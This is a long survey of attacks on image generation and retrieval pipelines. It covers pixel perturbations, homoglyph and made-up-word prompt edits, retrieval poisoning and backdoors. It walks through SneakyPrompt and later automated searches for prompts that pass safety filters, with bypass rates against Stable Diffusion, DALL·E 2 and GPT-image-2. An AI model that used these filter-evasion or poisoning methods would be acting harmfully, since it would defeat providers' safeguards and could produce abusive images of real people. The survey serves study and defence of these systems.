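# Adversarial attacks on image generation and retrieval pipelines, and attacks with synthetic images

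## How image generation pipelines work and how an attacker is described

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system err. The input an attacker builds to cause the error is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to 1988 and, in a more practical form, to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Much of the later work concerned photographs with slightly altered pixels.

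Text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written description, gave attackers more options. A user can reword a prompt, and an outsider can plant pictures where a generator will fetch them. Anyone with a generator can also synthesise a complete image to mislead another system, such as a classifier or a search tool. These attacks differ from older attacks mainly in what the attacker can change, so those are the place to start.

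### The pixel-bound attack

Take an image x, its correct label y and a classifier that labels x correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ, an array of numbers the size of the image, such that the classifier errs on x + δ. The usual formulation is

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ε is the attacker's budget. In the commonest version ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere between 112 and 128. People rarely notice. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show a photograph that a standard classifier labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 per pixel the label is wrong, and the picture looks the same.

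An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel once, by the full ε, in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, limits each pixel's total change to ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a classifier on images attacked this way to make it more resistant. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

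The bound assumes that the attacker is given an original image and must preserve it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and spammers who send advertisements as images create them from scratch. The bound is also a poor measure of how different two images look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by this measure.

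Gilmer and colleagues therefore set out a range of looser conditions. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright detector may crop or re-film it as long as viewers can still follow the fight. In other cases, the input need only look unsuspicious or carry a certain payload, or it need not meet any condition at all. Unrestricted adversarial examples, which need not stay close to any existing image, fall under these loosest conditions. So do most attacks on generators, because someone typing a prompt has no original image to preserve.

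Some papers apply the notation for image perturbations to prompts. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) defines an adversarial prompt as one that passes the safety filter and equals an original prompt plus a small perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It is hard to say what this distance measures because, unlike brightness, words don't vary smoothly, and changing one word can leave a prompt's meaning alone or reverse it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses ε differently, describing an attacker who maximises the harmfulness of the output while keeping the prompt's toxicity score below ε. This limit allows any amount of change to the wording, and it seems closer to the constraint that a filter really imposes.

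### The path of one prompt

Suppose a user asks a commercial service for "a lighthouse in a snowstorm".

A safety filter, which is a classifier or word list that blocks a prompt or a finished image, checks the request before any image model receives it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that can refuse a request at this stage, followed by a second check on all text and images that reach the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes an additional check that analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to detect malicious edits. The user controls all the input at this stage, so a malicious user attacks here, through the wording of the prompt or an uploaded image.

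Stricter safeguards can prevent more policy violations but also refuse more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test that replayed thousands of adversarial conversations against an earlier generator. With prompt and output blocking alone, 95.5% of outcomes complied with policy, and the system avoided wrongly refusing a permitted request 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, compliance rose to 97.1%, but the rate of avoiding wrongful refusals fell to 85.6%.

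The lighthouse prompt passes the check. A text encoder then turns its words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar items lie close together. An outsider cannot alter the encoder inside a hosted service, but several widely used encoders are public, and an attacker can study a copy on their own computer.

Some systems next look for reference material. A retrieval-augmented diffusion model also takes images from a database as input, and the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live web search data. Anyone who can add a picture to the database, or publish a page that the search will find, can therefore influence the lighthouse picture without any contact with the user. Caches can also let a stranger influence the picture, because a service may save computation by storing half-finished states from earlier requests and resuming from one of them when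 a similar prompt arrives.

The next stage generates the image. A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step, a network guided by the prompt's embedding estimates how much of the current picture is noise, and the system removes some of that noise, until an image remains. The generator in GPT-4o is instead autoregressive, meaning it produces an image as a sequence of pieces, each depending on the ones before, much as a language model produces words. In both designs, an outsider can attack this stage only through the model's weights or training data.

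A last filter checks the finished image. Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, ships with a filter that compares the image with 17 unsafe concepts, according to *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025). OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about its content policies. Animation is harder to check because a violation can arise from the movement between frames that are each harmless, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched Images 2.6, according to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026).

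The picture then leaves the service and may reach a classifier, a detector of AI-generated images or a knowledge base that will store it. An attacker could target each of these separately.

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on such pipelines into four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. The scheme works well for attacks that a user makes through the prompt. It has no separate level for attacks through a database or a cache, where the attacker and the user are different people.

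### Embeddings, similarity and retrieval

Retrieval and the Stable Diffusion filter both rest on CLIP, a pair of encoders that place texts and images in one shared embedding space. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images from the web so that a picture and its caption land near each other. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which captures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

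cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; the denominator divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries. With three, and invented numbers, let the lighthouse prompt have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and let the database hold these images:

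| Stored image | Embedding | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse in winter | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| Harbour in summer | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 |
| Bowl of soup | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Image planted by an attacker | (2, 3, 0) | 0.998 |

The retriever finds the stored items closest to a query with a nearest-neighbour search, which computes each item's similarity to the query, sorts the items by similarity and returns the top k. Before the attack, with k = 1, it returns the winter lighthouse. For the planted image, the products add up to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and dividing by the length, √13 ≈ 3.606, gives a similarity of 0.998. This is higher than the lighthouse's similarity, so the retriever now returns the planted image.

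This calculation doesn't depend on what the planted image looks like to a person. The image could show an advertisement, as long as the encoder maps it to the right place, which an attacker with a copy of the encoder can check in advance. The pixel-bound attack also applies here, because small changes to a picture can move its embedding just as they can change its label.

Stable Diffusion's output filter makes the same comparison and blocks a picture when its similarity to any of the 17 listed concepts exceeds a threshold. An attacker evading the filter therefore wants low similarity to every concept on the list, whereas one poisoning a database wants high similarity to the victim's query.

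### Five questions about an attacker

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, and whom the attack harms. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences often left these details vague. NIST uses several of these details to classify attacks.

An attacker may want one particular error (a targeted attack) or any error at all (an untargeted one). NIST also classifies attacks by whether they make a service unavailable, corrupt its results or leak private information. For generative systems, it adds misuse, where someone gets around the provider's restrictions. A user who gets a generator to produce a forbidden picture commits misuse. If a stranger turns another person's picture of a lighthouse into an advertisement, the attack corrupts a result, even if the picture breaks no content rule.

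An attacker may have the target model's weights and gradients (white-box), partial knowledge such as the architecture without the weights (grey-box), or no access to the weights or gradients (black-box). Black-box attackers often build an attack on a model they do have and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer, and it usually weakens the attack. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, a seven-step attack computed on the target classifier cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same attack reduced the target's accuracy only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy that had never trained on attacked images.

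Access means which parts of the pipeline the attacker can use or change, and it is easily confused with knowledge in papers. Someone who contributes to a public image collection may know nothing about the generator that uses it and still change what the generator produces. Conversely, a researcher with a full copy of an open model may only be able to send prompts to someone else's hosted version.

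An attacker's limits are the constraints on what they can try. Queries cost money, a planted picture may have to get past a moderator, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects a pattern of misuse. Timing also limits the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second has a significant advantage, because the defender can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them. A provider can update its filters at any time, so a prompt that worked on the day of an experiment may not work a month later.

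The victim is easy to overlook because in the textbook case it is whoever runs the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a person who evades a platform's filter to post compromising pictures of someone else. The platform fails to enforce its rule, but the harm falls on the person in the pictures, who was using neither the filter nor the service. The same pattern occurs when people use image generators to make sexual images of real people. When an attacker poisons a database, however, the user is a victim rather than the attacker.

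### Use time, poisoning and backdoors

Most prompt attacks happen at use time, when an attacker gives an input to a finished system. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful items in data that a system will train on or retrieve. Whether the data is used for training or retrieval makes a practical difference.

NIST's taxonomy for predictive systems places poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker inserts or modifies examples and thereby corrupts the model's weights. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that a text-to-image model trained on enough of them learns to draw the wrong thing for a given word. The provider may have to retrain the model to undo the damage. Poisoning a retrieval database does not change the weights. It takes effect as soon as the database includes the planted item, affects only queries close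 to that item, and lasts until someone notices the item and deletes it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early image backdoor, in which researchers added bright pixels to training pictures so that the model learned to respond to them. Without the trigger, such a model can behave normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at use time.

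### What an attack success rate counts

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet a stated success criterion. The rate can vary greatly depending on what counts as an attempt and what counts as success.

Mądry and colleagues' figures give two possible success rates for the attack. The classifier mislabeled 54.2% of the test images under attack, but it mislabeled 12.7% even without the attack. Of the images it originally labeled correctly, the attack made it mislabel about 48%. Success can be measured in more ways for image generators. Suppose an attacker submits 100 prompts, 80 pass the prompt filter, 50 lead to a picture that the service releases, and 30 of those pictures show what the attacker wanted. A paper could truthfully report a success rate of 80%, 50% or 30%, or 60% if it counts only the released pictures.

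For the Images 2.0 system card, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted the unsafe pictures that neither filter would have caught. In standard mode, the filters would have missed 27 of the 685 unsafe pictures, out of 3,112 pictures in all. In thinking mode, they would have missed 58 of 464, out of 6,944. The misses come to 3.9% of unsafe pictures in standard mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. As a share of all pictures, however, they are nearly equal, at 0.9% and 0.8%, because the model produced a much smaller proportion of unsafe pictures in thinking mode.

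Rates from separate tests are even harder to compare. In September OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again as a baseline for version 2.5, and this time 1.64% of adversarial prompts produced an unsafe picture that the filters missed. The two variants of version 2.5 had rates of 1.09% and 1.41%, neither significantly different from the baseline. For version 2.6, Arab 48 reported in November, the rates were 1.72% and 2.14% on 3,077 prompts. OpenAI found no significant overall difference when it ran versions 2.5 and 2.6 side by side, even though the published rates for 2.6 are higher.

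Defining success takes as much care as choosing the denominator. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test of language models. Under OpenAI's policy, complying would clearly have been a violation for one request, borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence about safety. The judge is the model or person that decides whether an output counts as a success. When the judge is a model, its errors also affect the rate.

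An attacker is also described by the number of tries allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on a language model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The apparently stronger attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests with no attack technique, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success.

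Diffusion models start from fresh random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The same arithmetic for repeated attempts therefore applies to each prompt, but not directly to an average across prompts, such as OpenAI's 1.64%. That figure could come from many prompts that each succeed about once in sixty tries, or from a few that succeed nearly every time while the rest never do. Repetition helps an attacker far more in the first case.

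## Look-alike characters and small prompt edits that change the picture

The victim of these attacks is the user, who can type an ordinary prompt, get a picture that doesn't match it, and reread the prompt without finding anything wrong. Neither the prompt nor the picture has to break any rule, so the attacks don't involve safety filters. They work because people recognise letters by their shapes, while a text encoder receives their numeric codes.

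### Letters, codes and tokens

Unicode, the standard encoding for text, gives every character a number. The Latin capital A, the Greek capital alpha and the Cyrillic capital A look the same in most fonts but have different numbers. Security researchers call such look-alikes homoglyphs.

A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens, the units that the text encoder processes. CLIP's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together. A common English word such as "of" becomes a single token, while a rare word becomes several. If a Greek omicron replaces the first letter of "of", the word no longer matches its usual token, so the tokeniser uses smaller tokens for the omicron and the f. The encoder then computes the embedding from a different list of tokens, which contains no information about the omicron's resemblance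 to an o.

A speech synthesis test suggests that much of the effect of *homoglyphs* (look-alike characters) comes from their different character codes. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) replaced between 10% and 100% of the letters in the input text with homoglyphs. As that share grew, the word error rate rose from 26.67% to 119.55% for a system that reads character codes (the rate can exceed 100% when a system adds words) and from 5.00% to 34.88% for a system that reads the text as a picture.

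### How one letter changes the picture

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tested look-alike characters on two image generators, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They usually changed one letter in an unimportant word, such as an article or preposition. When they asked DALL·E 2 for a sunlit city, it produced cities in various styles. When they replaced the article "a" with a Greek letter, it produced traditional Greek architecture, and two of the pictures resembled Athens. Korean, Indian and Arabic characters in a request for a photo of an actress changed the faces, clothes and jewellery to match stereotypes of those cultures. Stable Diffusion showed similar effects, though they were sometimes less clear.

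Replacing a letter in the subject's name with a look-alike character can remove the subject from the image. When the prompt had one Cyrillic letter in "Big Ben", DALL·E 2 drew rainy places without the tower. Struppek and colleagues could hide every object they tried, although a name of several words needed a look-alike in each word.

The cultural shift probably comes from the training data. Among CLIP's 400 million training images, captions containing Greek letters are more likely than most to accompany pictures of Greece. To check that the text encoder was responsible, Struppek and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a Latin letter from that of a foreign one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted in much the same way, even though the prompt contained no foreign character.

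They also ran a statistical test on the embeddings alone. For each word w, it computes

s(w) = mean similarity of w to Latin letters − mean similarity of w to letters of the other script

They compared seven words such as "Washington" and "Berlin" with seven such as "Athens" and "Crete". The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s over all 14 words. It cannot exceed 2 for groups of equal size. The effect size was 1.81 for Greek and Arabic, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for a set of letters used in African languages, all statistically significant. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages had effect sizes between −0.46 and 0.40, none of them significant. This suggests that the bias comes from mostly English training data, and that tokenisation alone does not produce it.

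For the pictures, Struppek and colleagues defined a measure called Relative Bias:

Relative Bias = (1/N) Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture from the plain prompt, x̃ᵢ is the picture from the same random noise with the foreign character added to the prompt, and zᵢ is a version of the prompt that names the culture, such as "Greek". S is the cosine similarity computed with a separately trained CLIP model. If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, the bias for that pair is 25%. The experiment used ten prompts each for people, buildings and miscellaneous subjects, and Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures per prompt. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, the Korean and African letters strongly affected people, and the Arabic letter affected all three groups. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect.

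This measurement doesn't quite match the attack, because it adds the foreign character on its own, where a nationality adjective would go, and a user might well notice a stray "o" there. Many of the prompts, such as those about national flags or traditional food, also call for a culture without naming one. The evidence for a hidden replacement inside a word therefore comes mostly from the example pictures. Struppek and colleagues add that the effect can weaken or vanish in longer prompts, and that an explicit detail such as blond hair can override it.

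### Retraining the encoder

Struppek and colleagues' proposed repair, homoglyph unlearning, changes only the text encoder. It starts with two copies of the encoder, E and E′, and trains E′ while E stays fixed. The training minimises

−S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ S(E(z), E′(z with look-alike h))

averaged over many English prompts z. The first term keeps ordinary prompts where they were, so the image generator still works without retraining. The second moves each altered prompt to the embedding of its Latin original. After 500 training steps on five look-alikes of the letter o, nearly all of the measured bias had gone. A standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, barely changed, from 17.05 to 17.22.

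Five characters are a small fraction of the 149,186 in Unicode at the time. A service could instead detect mixed scripts and warn the user, or map look-alikes to Latin letters. Blocking every non-Latin character would be simpler but would exclude people who need their own script for a name or a place. Struppek and colleagues also point out that some users may want the effect, since a letter from their own script moves the model away from its Western defaults.

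### Made-up words

Word pieces can also carry meaning in strings that are nonsense to a reader. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked DALL·E 2 for pictures containing written text, then used the gibberish it drew as a new prompt. One phrase produced birds, and they concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary. But another phrase produced insects and pests in only about half of the pictures, and they found reliable phrases hard to find.

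The claim drew quick objections. Vice reported that researcher Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the insect phrase and got sea creatures and rocks. According to IFLScience, he also repeated an experiment with talking whales and got different gibberish, though he accepted that the bird phrase worked every time. An article in The Conversation noted that people had selected the published examples from many outputs, and that DALL·E 2 has to produce an image even when the prompt is nonsense.

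Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more ordinary explanation for why the phrase produces birds. It shares its opening tokens with the Latin names of two bird families, so much of its meaning may come from how it is tokenised. This fits Daras and Dimakis's own conjecture that the phrase's embedding lies close to that of "bird", and it makes "vocabulary" a misleading word for what they found.

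Millière then built such words deliberately. Some combined pieces of words for the same thing in several languages, while others resembled the names of species, medicines or European towns. Many worked on DALL·E 2, but they transferred unevenly to DALL·E mini, a smaller and unrelated model, where a word for butterflies produced mushrooms and a word for birds produced houses. He showed sample pictures but reported no success rates. Made-up words are easy to notice, so they are more useful to a user trying to get past a word filter (the goal of the automated searches in the next section) than to someone trying to deceive that user.

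### Choosing characters by their effect on the embedding

If the embedding determines the picture, an attacker can search for harmful characters without generating any pictures. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, assumed an attacker with a copy of the CLIP text encoder and no access to the image generator. The attacker appends five characters to a prompt x, giving x′, and chooses them to solve

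minimise cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

where τ is the text encoder. This attack is untargeted. An earlier one needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each prompt.

Zhuang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 matched the original prompt, averaging over 20 prompts with ten pictures each. The score was 0.277 without an attack, 0.271 with five random characters, and 0.203 with characters chosen by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates its best candidates. The small drop with random characters shows that the choice of characters caused most of the fall. The averages don't give an attack success rate, because a fall of 27% could come from a slight mismatch in every picture or from a complete change of subject in some of them.

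The targeted version tries to erase one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences that mention the object, made a second version of each without the object, and kept only the entries of the embedding that moved in the same direction in all ten pairs. They then minimised the similarity over those entries. The match between the pictures and the unwanted object fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a smaller drop than in the untargeted attack. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) extended targeted attacks by using gradients to find the prompts.

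Some edits are hard to classify as attacks because they change the prompt's meaning. Changing one letter can turn "bear" into "beer", and a model that then draws beer has followed the prompt correctly. Synonyms can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) avoided them because a rarer word may have a second meaning, which the model may draw.

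Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore barred edits that create new English words when they retested Zhuang and colleagues' objective. They allowed one to four single-character edits anywhere in a caption. They also trained a more robust encoder to keep the embedding of an edited caption close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. This is much the same idea as homoglyph unlearning, but their training covered arbitrary character changes instead of five fixed look-alikes. The table gives the match between the pictures and the original captions, multiplied by 100, on a standard set of photo captions. They searched for harmful edits separately against each encoder.

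| Edits | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With robust encoder | SDXL | With robust encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

SDXL, a larger successor with two text encoders, did only slightly better than version 1.5. Robust training helped, but four edits still caused a large loss. The original version 1.5 drew a footballer after two edits to a caption about a bear.

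### Newer text encoders

The test is from 2025, but both generators are older and use CLIP encoders. Many newer systems use language models to interpret prompts, and the evidence about them is less direct. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compared several image generators on altered prompts and found Kolors the most stable. The comparison was between complete systems, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the text encoder.

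*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chatbots often restore the original character from a look-alike, but that most failed to identify one readable look-alike of the digit 7. The paper tested this by asking the chatbots about the character, which is easier than noticing it unprompted in a long request.

In *Imag-Eval* (2026), typos in prompts still led current image models to make larger errors in the text drawn inside pictures. In 30% of the failures examined, the model introduced a different misspelling from the one specified. A misspelt sign is a much smaller fault than a missing subject, so newer encoders plausibly resist single look-alikes better than CLIP did in 2022. These results don't show that a search designed for those encoders would fail.

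### Getting into someone else's prompt

In all these experiments, the researchers altered the prompts themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to alter a prompt that someone else will submit. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this through a tool that improves prompts, a supplier of ready-made prompts, a browser plugin, or a script on a website. The attacker might want to spread racist stereotypes or make a competitor's service look broken. An attacker who relies on a trigger word to activate a poisoned retriever also has to get that word into text that someone else submits.

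A malicious plugin could rewrite the whole prompt, so small edits are useful mainly when the user might check the text. Look-alike characters can go unnoticed in that check, but five random-looking characters at the end of a sentence probably would not, unless the tool hides the final prompt. Copied text seems the easiest route for look-alikes, since it requires no control over the victim's software. Copied text can also cause the fault without an attacker because, as *Data interference* (2025) notes, people already use homoglyphs widely on social media.

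## SneakyPrompt: automated search for prompts that pass a safety filter

A user who wants a picture that a service forbids can reword their own prompt, so this attacker does not need access to anyone else's text. The attack harms the provider by getting around its rule, and it can harm a real person shown in the picture. In early attempts, people wrote the prompts by hand. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) describe *SneakyPrompt*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, as the first automated attack of this kind.

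### The search problem

Let p be a prompt that the service blocks, M the image generator and F the safety filter, with F = 1 for a blocked request and F = 0 for an accepted one. The attacker looks for a different prompt p′ such that

F(p′) = 0 and cos(I(M(p′)), T(p)) ≥ δ, using at most Q queries

where I and T are CLIP's image and text encoders. The similarity condition means that the new picture must still match the old, forbidden description. Without it, a request for a bowl of soup would count as a success. In their main experiments Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.26 and Q to 60. For comparison, when they removed the filter and ran the forbidden prompts directly, the pictures had an average similarity of 0.298.

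Unlike the pixel-bound attack, this formulation restricts the picture that comes out and not the change to the input.

The attacker has black-box access, so each prompt returns only a picture or a refusal. They also run a public text encoder on their own computer, and it can differ from the one the service uses. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, the attack succeeded every time, averaging 9.5 queries with a similar encoder and 9.6 with an exact copy. Keeping the encoder secret would therefore have done little to protect the service, at least from an attacker with a related version of CLIP.

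SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning to choose its rewordings. A small neural network generates a candidate prompt, and the program sends it to the service. If the service returns a picture, the reward is the picture's similarity to the forbidden description. If the service refuses, the network receives a small penalty, which grows as the search uses up its queries. After each response, the program updates the network to favour the kinds of changes that earned rewards.

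Reinforcement learning mainly reduces the number of queries SneakyPrompt needs. Random search also bypassed Stable Diffusion's filter every time, but it took 1,094 queries on average, which would be expensive and easy for a provider to notice.

### Results on Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2

Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 forbidden prompts. They also wanted a test they could illustrate without offensive pictures, so they trained a filter to block cats and dogs and attacked it with 100 prompts about those animals. In the table, the bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that passed the filter. To measure re-use, the researchers sent the successful prompts again.

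| Filter | Original prompts blocked | Bypass rate | Average queries | Bypass rate on re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.8% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 63% | 100% | 9.5 | 69.4% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.2 | 71.5% |
| Image classifier using CLIP | 82% | 100% | 22.3 | 69.7% |
| Cat and dog classifier | 81% | 99.4% | 17.3 | 59.3% |
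| DALL·E 2 (unknown filter) | 100% | 57.2% | 24.5 | 100% |

SneakyPrompt bypassed the six filters on Stable Diffusion at an average rate of 96.4%, with fewer than 15 queries. On DALL·E 2, three older methods for fooling text classifiers and three other prompt attacks all had bypass rates of 0%, except for one that reached 1%.

The rates in the re-use column depend on what the filter examines. A text filter makes the same decision whenever it receives the same prompt, but an image filter judges a new picture each time, and roughly three or four in ten re-used prompts failed against image filters. DALL·E 2's 100% is consistent with a filter that reads the prompt, although Yang and colleagues could not inspect that filter.

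SneakyPrompt also tests a countermeasure that rejects any prompt containing non-English words. When the search was limited to English words, it needed about three more queries on average, and its bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's own filter stayed at 100%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger filters are more robust, since the text classifier, with 67 million parameters, was the hardest of the six to pass. The evidence for this is weak, because the CLIP-based image classifier has about a tenth as many parameters as the ordinary image classifier, yet the attack needed more queries to get past it.

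A more serious problem is that a bypass rate does not measure how many forbidden pictures were produced. Yang and colleagues checked the content using a standard measure of distance between two collections of images. The distance from a collection of real explicit images was 113 for explicit pictures from an unfiltered Stable Diffusion and 299 for pictures of cats and dogs. For the pictures that SneakyPrompt obtained from DALL·E 2, it was 187 during the search and 243 when the prompts were re-used. Every re-used prompt passed the filter, but the resulting pictures had a distance closer to that of the cats and dogs than to that of the explicit Stable Diffusion pictures. Some of that distance may come from DALL·E 2's different style, and a distance between collections does not show how many individual pictures were explicit.

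The conference's reviewers objected that DALL·E 2 was the only closed service in the evaluation. Yang and colleagues replied that other services lacked a well-documented programming interface or charged too much. They had reported the attack to OpenAI and to Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion. Stability AI wanted to work with them on stronger filters, and OpenAI did not respond.

The DALL·E 2 result did not carry over to DALL·E 3. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) ran SneakyPrompt against the newer model and found a success rate of 0% when people checked the pictures.

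### Why a prompt can pass the filter and still work

Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the attack works because rewording a prompt affects the filter much more than the generator. The text classifier, which treats any score above 0.5 as forbidden, gave the original prompts an average of 0.976 and the adversarial prompts 0.482. The similarity of the pictures to the forbidden description fell only from 0.298 to 0.267.

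Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. Let c be a visual concept in the original prompt p, and let A(p, c) stand for how recognisable that concept is to a component of the system. A prompt p′ exploits the discrepancy when

A_filter(p′, c) ≪ A_filter(p, c) and A_generator(p′, c) ≈ A_generator(p, c)

A safety filter classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, while a generator's text encoder converts it into a representation that guides image generation. The filter and generator usually use different tokenisers and encoders, so a wording that prevents one from detecting a concept may not affect the other.

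Neither quantity in the definition is observable. Li and colleagues measure how well an attack that searches for such prompts works, rather than measuring the size of the gap directly. Their attacker estimates both quantities from public filters and CLIP, and sends no queries to the target while building a prompt. They combined two prompt filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion to make six test systems, and attacked each with 150 forbidden descriptions, mostly of adult content.

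On average, 62.3% of the prompts passed the filter. When each prompt got four tries and one unsafe picture was enough to count, only 29.2% produced an unsafe picture according to one automatic judge, and 33.3% according to another. With a single try, the rates were 23.6% and 26.0%. A filter based on a language model let through 49.3% of the prompts, compared with 75.3% for a smaller text classifier.

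An older attack got 59.3% of its prompts past the language-model filter, more than Li and colleagues' method, but only 11% to 17% of them led to an unsafe picture, because its rewording also hid the forbidden concept from the generator. SneakyPrompt, which Li and colleagues ran for comparison, got about a third of its prompts past each filter and produced unsafe pictures for between 5% and 21% of them, depending on the system and the judge. Its bypass rates were higher in 2023, but the filters and prompts were different, so the drop is hard to interpret.

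To measure how much the discrepancy contributed, Li and colleagues removed the step that screens candidate changes for it. The bypass rate fell to 52.3% and the success rates to 25.7% and 28.8%. This loss of about four points probably understates the importance of the discrepancy, the paper's central idea, because the remaining search still rewards prompts that get past the filter and that CLIP places near the original. Such prompts exploit the same discrepancy.

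They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-2, whose safeguards are unknown to outsiders. 93.3% of the prompts passed, and the two judges counted 26.7% and 40.0% as successes. The percentages are consistent with a small sample of 45 prompts, and the judges disagreed widely. For SneakyPrompt, one counted 11.1% as successes and the other 33.3%.

Some prompts pass safety filters without any search. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of cultural blind spots in safety evaluation, sent culture-specific prompts to five image generators, each with a prompt filter and an image filter. Across the generators, 94.4% to 97.8% of these prompts got past both filters, compared with 83.6% to 90.7% of the control prompts. The second filter added little because both filters depend on surface cues that the culture-specific prompts seldom contain.

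### Filters on prompts and on pictures

A prompt filter uses little compute because it can reject a request before the service generates an image. It also helps considerably against people who don't disguise what they want. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DSS*, tested ordinary harmful prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt filter called Latent Guard reduced the share of images with sexual content from 69.4% to 21.0%, and the share with violent content from 85.0% to 24.0%.

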